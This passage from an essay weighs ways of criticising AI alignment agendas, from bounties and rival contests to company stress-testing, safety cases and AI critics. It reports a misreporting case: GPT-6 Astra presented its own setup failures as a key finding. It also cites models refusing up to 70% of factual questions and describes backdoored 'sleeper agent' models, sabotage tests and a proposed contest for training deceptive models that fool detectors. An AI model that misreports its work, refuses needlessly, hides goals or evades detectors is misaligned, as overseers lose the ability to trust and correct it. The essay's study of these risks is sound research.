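Researchers can also write down what would make them change course and when they will check for it. An interpretability team might record that it will drop a tool that hasn't beaten a simple baseline on a practical task within a year. Google DeepMind's team reached a similar conclusion about its sparse autoencoders, but only after more than a year of work.

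Medicine provides indirect evidence that such commitments matter. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large trials that a US government institute had funded to test treatments and supplements for heart disease. Among trials published before 2000, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit. Among later trials, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, 2 of 25 did. Other things changed over the same years, and better standard care may have left new treatments less room to help. But researchers who can choose their main outcome after seeing the data have more chances to find a benefit.

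A crux is easy to write too vaguely, and a researcher who misses their own deadline can always find a reason to extend it. Publishing the crux helps because other people can then ask about it. But it also leaves the researcher less free to change plans, even though a sensible plan may change for reasons nobody foresaw.

### Reviewers, devil's advocates and bounty hunters

Alignment has few formal referees, so a proposal's reception may depend heavily on who wrote it. Reviewers elsewhere do respond to names. Jürgen Huber and colleagues sent referees a finance paper written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior researcher. 65% of referees recommended rejection when they saw only the junior author's name, compared with 48% when they saw no name and 23% when they saw only the laureate's.

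One suggestion for alignment is a contest in which judges receive two anonymous proposals and decide which has the better answer to each safety problem in turn. Judges would have to ask the same questions of both, which makes selective scrutiny harder. The side-by-side comparison matters more than the anonymity. The swapped-argument experiments and their successors suggest that people are strict mainly with conclusions they reject, and a judge will recognise a debate proposal whoever wrote it. Judges would also often guess the names, because many people in the field know each other's unpublished ideas.

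Organisations that want more direct criticism sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the plan. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared such advocates with sincere dissenters in 2001. Small groups discussed how much compensation an injured person should receive, with one member arguing for a minority view. A sincere dissenter led the others to produce more and better ideas than any of three kinds of devil's advocate, including one who held the view but had also been told to argue for it. People seem to treat an argument as part of a game when they know somebody assigned it.

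The experiment measured the groups' ideas rather than the flaws they found, and the groups had nothing at stake. An older review by Charles Schwenk found that decision-makers did better with a devil's advocate than with expert advice that nobody challenged. An assigned critic therefore seems better than none, and a sincere critic seems better than an assigned one. A research group could apply both findings by asking everyone for a private estimate of the project's chances of success, then giving the most pessimistic member time to write the case against it. ARC's breaker is also an assigned critic, but readers can check the counterexamples.

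Sincere critics may still not bother, because checking someone else's work is slow and earns little credit. The ERROR project, which the psychologist Malte Elson and colleagues started at the University of Bern in 2024, pays reviewers up to 1,000 Swiss francs to examine an influential published paper. They can also earn a bonus of up to 2,500 francs, depending on how serious the errors are. The project began with 250,000 francs, enough for about 100 papers at 2,500 francs each.

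Authors have to agree to the review first, and they receive a smaller payment for cooperating. Their consent gives the reviewer access to data and code, but authors who suspect a serious error can refuse. The refusals would be informative if the project published them, though some authors would refuse only because they were busy.

A bounty of this kind would suit much of alignment research. None of the ten papers in Navaie's pilot cited an outside audit, and an unpaid commenter found the main weakness in Redwood's first report. A bounty of a few thousand dollars would be very little next to the research team's salaries for a year.

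Bounties work less well on an agenda's premises. If a reviewer shows that a table contains the wrong numbers, the authors will usually have to agree. If the reviewer says that the project depends on deception being hard for models, the authors may reply that they know this and disagree that it is a flaw. Someone then has to decide whether it counts as an error, and a critic paid by the seriousness of the flaw has a reason to exaggerate. The bounty could pay only for flaws that led the authors to change their plans, but then a critic with a valid objection would earn nothing if the authors were stubborn.

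### Rivals who attack one another's designs

Cryptographers have found a way to reward people for finding deep flaws. In 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers worldwide to submit ciphers for a new encryption standard. It published all 15 accepted designs and let anyone attack them for about two years before choosing a winner. Several audience members, including some who had designed rival entries, worked out an attack on Deutsche Telekom's entry, MAGENTA, at the conference where its designers introduced it.

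NIST started another contest in 2016, this time for methods that would resist quantum computers, and accepted 69 entries for the first round. Two of the teams show how well rivalry can direct the search for flaws. Jintai Ding had helped design a signature scheme called Rainbow, and Ward Beullens had helped design LUOV, which rested on related mathematics. In 2019, Ding and colleagues published an attack on LUOV, and LUOV did not reach the next round. Rainbow became a finalist, but in 2022 Beullens published an attack that recovered a Rainbow key in a weekend on a laptop.

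Each team had the skill to understand the other's design, full access to it, and a strong reason to break it, so neither needed to overcome its own bias. Anyone can run an attack and see whether it works, so the attackers' stake in the result didn't matter. NIST could drop an entry regardless of how its designers felt about it.

The contest also shows that rivals can miss a flaw. SIKE let two people agree on a secret key by taking hidden routes through a network of elliptic curves. It rested on an idea from 2011, and in July 2022 NIST chose it as one of four entries for further study. Less than four weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that took about an hour on a single processor core to recover a key for the smallest version in the submission. The scheme required each person to publish information about where their route sent certain points. Castryck and Decru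 used that information and a theorem Ernst Kani had published in 1997 to check guesses about the hidden route one step at a time.

The theorem was older than SIKE, and cryptographers had studied the scheme for 11 years without applying it. Microsoft had offered $50,000 for breaking a smaller version. Comparing two teams' lists of flaws in 2021 would not have revealed this one, because hardly any cryptographer knew the mathematics it depended on. But Castryck had co-designed another scheme based on routes between elliptic curves, so he knew the area well and, if anything, had a reason to want it to stay respectable.

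Attackers also make mistakes, and openness exposes those as well as flaws in the designs. In April 2024, Yilei Chen announced a quantum algorithm that would have threatened the mathematical problem behind several of the winning designs. Two other researchers independently found an error in it within about a week.

An alignment contest would lack a clear definition of a successful attack, which such contests depend on. Nobody can run a future AI system to see whether debate fails on it. But some smaller questions have checkable answers. Each team could enter a method for detecting hidden goals, then train models meant to fool the other teams' methods. The organiser would know which models had a hidden goal. Unlike rivals designing a joint test, the teams would have to agree only on the rules, and a clever attack would earn its inventor credit.

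Teams in the contest would probably attack each other's weakest technical points and leave unchallenged any premise they all had to accept to enter. The SIKE case suggests inviting people from neighbouring fields and keeping the contest open for years. Teams might also learn how to train highly deceptive models, so the organiser would need to keep those models small or contained.

### What AI companies test

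AI companies have more access to their systems than anyone else, and some have begun to organise criticism of their own safety work. Much of this criticism consists of testing models, which can show how one system behaves in the situations the testers thought of. To test an agenda, companies have to find out whether a method, such as training on human feedback, would prevent or reveal bad behaviour, including in later systems. A model may behave well despite poor safety training because it isn't capable of anything worse.

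Anthropic set up an alignment stress-testing team in early 2024 to show how the company's alignment plans could fail. Hubinger (2024), in *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, calls it a "second line of defense". One group of employees tests a new model's capabilities and designs its safeguards, and the stress-testing team then looks for flaws in that group's reports. Its comments help the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, decide what to do.

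The team also tests methods directly. In its "sleeper agents" study, it deliberately trained models to write vulnerable code when the prompt indicated that a certain year had arrived. It then applied the standard safety training of the time, and the hidden behaviour survived. This result counted against the agenda being tested, because it suggested that the usual training might not correct a model that had become deceptive. The study did not show how often models become deceptive by themselves, and critics could fairly say that behaviour planted on purpose may be harder to remove than behaviour that arises by accident.

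Hubinger sees two uses for such models. If developers learn to make strong arguments that advanced systems are safe, the models can be used to test those arguments. If they don't, the models may help persuade people to pause. The team has excellent access and has published results that were awkward for its employer. But its members are employees who advise rather than decide, and outsiders can't know what they found and did not publish.

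Anthropic has also assessed the risk that its deployed models would sabotage people's work. Its 2025 report concluded that the risk was "very low but not fully negligible", according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. The stress-testing team and METR both reviewed the report. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with every step of the argument. It could dispute individual steps because Anthropic had written the argument down, which test scores alone would not have allowed.

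In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, which kept them from making things up but also made them less useful. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily than its own models with simulated misuse, but that o3 behaved as well as Claude or better in most of its tests. Each company stood to gain from finding flaws in the other's models, so Anthropic's praise for o3 is quite credible.

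In the exercise, each company ran new tests on the other's models but could not examine how they had been trained. The tests could therefore show that GPT-4.1 was too helpful to a pretend criminal, but not whether the fault lay in OpenAI's whole approach or in one batch of training data. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which is not a competitor, has run similar tests. It had three Anthropic models, including one pre-release version, work as research assistants in a simulated AI company and checked whether they tried to sabotage safety work. These tests are independent, but they also cover only particular models.

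Safety cases come closer to testing an agenda. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to the most advanced AI systems, on the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough. If a developer's explanation relies on monitoring, it has to include reasons to think the monitoring works. This puts the agenda's premises in writing, where critics can challenge them.

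In September 2026, OpenAI adopted the idea for training as well as release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before the company continues any of its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, which reward a model for good results. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because new abilities can emerge at each stage and nobody can yet make the arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

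OpenAI's rules require someone outside the training team to write a dissent report on the safety case for a training run, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, published by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The dissenter looks for holes in the case and estimates the risk separately, and the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can stop the run. If someone later discovers a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI should be ready to pause every run that depends on that case.

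The veto is a real change from OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, under which a group of internal experts recommended safeguards and the company's leaders could accept or reject the advice, overseen by a board committee. Now a single worried leader can prevail. But the people with a veto also answer for the company's progress, and the dissenter has no veto. The dissenter is also assigned to criticise, so OpenAI would do better to choose someone who already has doubts. Employees may hesitate to volunteer after the October dismissals. Korbak, Wang and Balesni mention in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that Wang had co-led the safety cases programme.

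In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate precautions for research, use by staff and public release, and the company now reviews a model before it moves from one stage to the next. The board's Safety and Security Committee can also delay a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, quotes court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more data had caused delays at other times. This testimony is the best public evidence that any of these critics has changed a company's decision, but it does not show whether the delays exposed a flaw.

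| Practice | What it mainly tests | Who criticises | Power over the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's stress-testing team | Safety methods and the company's own assessments | Employees | Advises the people who decide |
| Anthropic and OpenAI's cross-evaluation | Models | A rival company | None |
| AISI's sabotage tests | Models | A government institute | Depends on the company |
| OpenAI's dissent reports | The argument that a training run is safe | An employee from another team | The training team must reply |
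| OpenAI's leadership review | The same argument | Executives | Each can stop the run |
| OpenAI's board committee | Decisions about release | Board members | Can delay or halt a release |

Older industries have learned that a safety case can merely confirm what everyone already believes. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer had finished the aircraft's safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They had left many of the hazards they identified unresolved, and the independent adviser hired to check their work did not check it properly. OpenAI's dissent report addresses this danger, provided that the dissenter has enough time and the team's reply has to satisfy someone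 outside the team.

### Using AI systems as critics

AI critics could solve the problem of how much effort criticism takes. A model can read an agenda's entire output overnight. It can also review confidential work without leaking it to a rival, and it has no funding at stake.

Early results were promising, even with models far less capable than today's. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI found that people spotted about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had a model's criticisms to read. In 2024, OpenAI trained a model to criticise computer code, and it caught more deliberately inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also invented more problems. Weixin Liang and colleagues compared GPT-4's comments with human reviews of papers submitted to the *Nature* family of journals. About 31% of GPT-4's points also appeared in a given human review, while about 29% of one human reviewer's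 points appeared in another's. By that measure GPT-4 was like one more referee, but the measure counts agreement with people, so it leaves out any real flaw that the people missed.

AI models can be poor judges of their own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports how six recent models did on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In the research tasks they tended to keep their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. Researchers who overlook flaws in their own agendas have a similar problem.

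In an earlier round of the same project, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on other models. Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A researcher who had considered the opposite would have wondered whether a mistake in the set-up could produce the same result.

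A model that prefers its own output could still be good at finding flaws in human agendas, but these findings are a reason not to let it check research it helped write. Companies increasingly use their models for both writing and checking research. Using another company's model as the checker should reduce this bias but may not remove it, because most models learned from much the same text, including years of posts in which alignment researchers defend their premises.

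Deciding who will check an AI critic is harder. In an essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic about empirical work, which people can test much like other science, than about conceptual work, which they can judge mainly by thinking about it. Human experts disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so they can't easily provide the examples of good judgement that a model would need to learn from. They can often tell that a human colleague is trying to be helpful, but when a model makes a persuasive objection, it may be right or may only have learned what persuasive objections sound like.

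Carlsmith suggests using AI first for empirical research that people can check, including research on how to evaluate AI systems, and then relying on the results to automate the rest. AI critics could likewise start with flaws that people can check. They are probably ready to search for missing baselines, coding errors and faulty statistics, and the DeepMind and Redwood cases suggest that such checks would catch important mistakes. AI critics' objections to an agenda's premises may be valuable too, but its proponents can dismiss those as easily as a human critic's.

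A laboratory could measure an AI critic's value with the two-list method. Researchers would list the flaws they see in their own unpublished draft, run the critic on it, and have a neutral judge rule on any objection not on their list. If the critic raised 100 objections and 10 were real, the researchers would have to read 90 bad ones to find them. Whether that was worth the effort would depend on how many of the 10 they had already listed.

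### Choosing a remedy for each cause

These designs deal with different causes, so a remedy for one can be useless for another. For example, hiding a researcher's name doesn't help an employee who is afraid to speak, and a veto won't reveal a premise that everybody on the committee shares.

| Design | Cause it addresses | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considering the opposite | Selective scrutiny | Minutes | Good, but from students |
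| Premortem | Doubts people keep to themselves | An hour or two | Lowers confidence; may not find more flaws |
| Written cruxes | Slow response to known flaws | Little time, some freedom | Indirect, from medical trials |
| Anonymous comparison | Deference to well-known names, uneven standards | Reviewers' time | Good on names, untested on agendas |
| Sincere dissenter | Selective scrutiny within a team | Time and friction | A few small experiments |
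| Error bounty | Too little reward for checking | A few thousand dollars a paper | A recent project in other sciences |
| Contest between rivals | Selective scrutiny, weak rewards for critics | Years, and rules for what counts as a break | Strong in cryptography |
| Critics from other fields | Shared premises | Time to learn the subject | Single cases |
| Review with a veto | Critics whom leaders can ignore | Delayed projects | Two formal delays at OpenAI |
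| AI critic | Too little time to check | Sorting out false objections | Good for code, mixed for research |

Institutions have the weakest remedy for premises that researchers share. A critic from another field may not know enough to see what an agenda depends on, and may adopt the premises while learning about it. Researchers could help by writing their premises down in plain language, as a good safety case requires.

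None of the exercises on the list removes the bias blind spot, so researchers who are sure they are fair may skip the voluntary ones. Funders and employers could prevent this by making the exercises routine for everyone, so that nobody has to admit to needing them.

More criticism isn't always better, because researchers spend time on every objection to their agenda, including the mistaken ones, and a young agenda may look hopeless only because nobody has worked on its problems yet. If critics could stop any project in which they found a serious flaw, they would probably stop all of them. At an early stage, it is safer to give critics a right to a public reply and to reserve vetoes for decisions such as training or releasing a powerful model, where a mistake could harm other people.

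A funder could test fairly cheaply whether any of this works on alignment researchers. Suppose it makes 40 grants of $500,000 and randomly chooses 20 of the projects to receive a critic from a rival agenda, with each critic paid $15,000. After a year, judges who don't know which projects had a critic would count the real flaws each team had found and acted on. The funder would also ask the teams with critics whether they were glad to have had one. The critics would cost $300,000, or 1.5% of the money granted.
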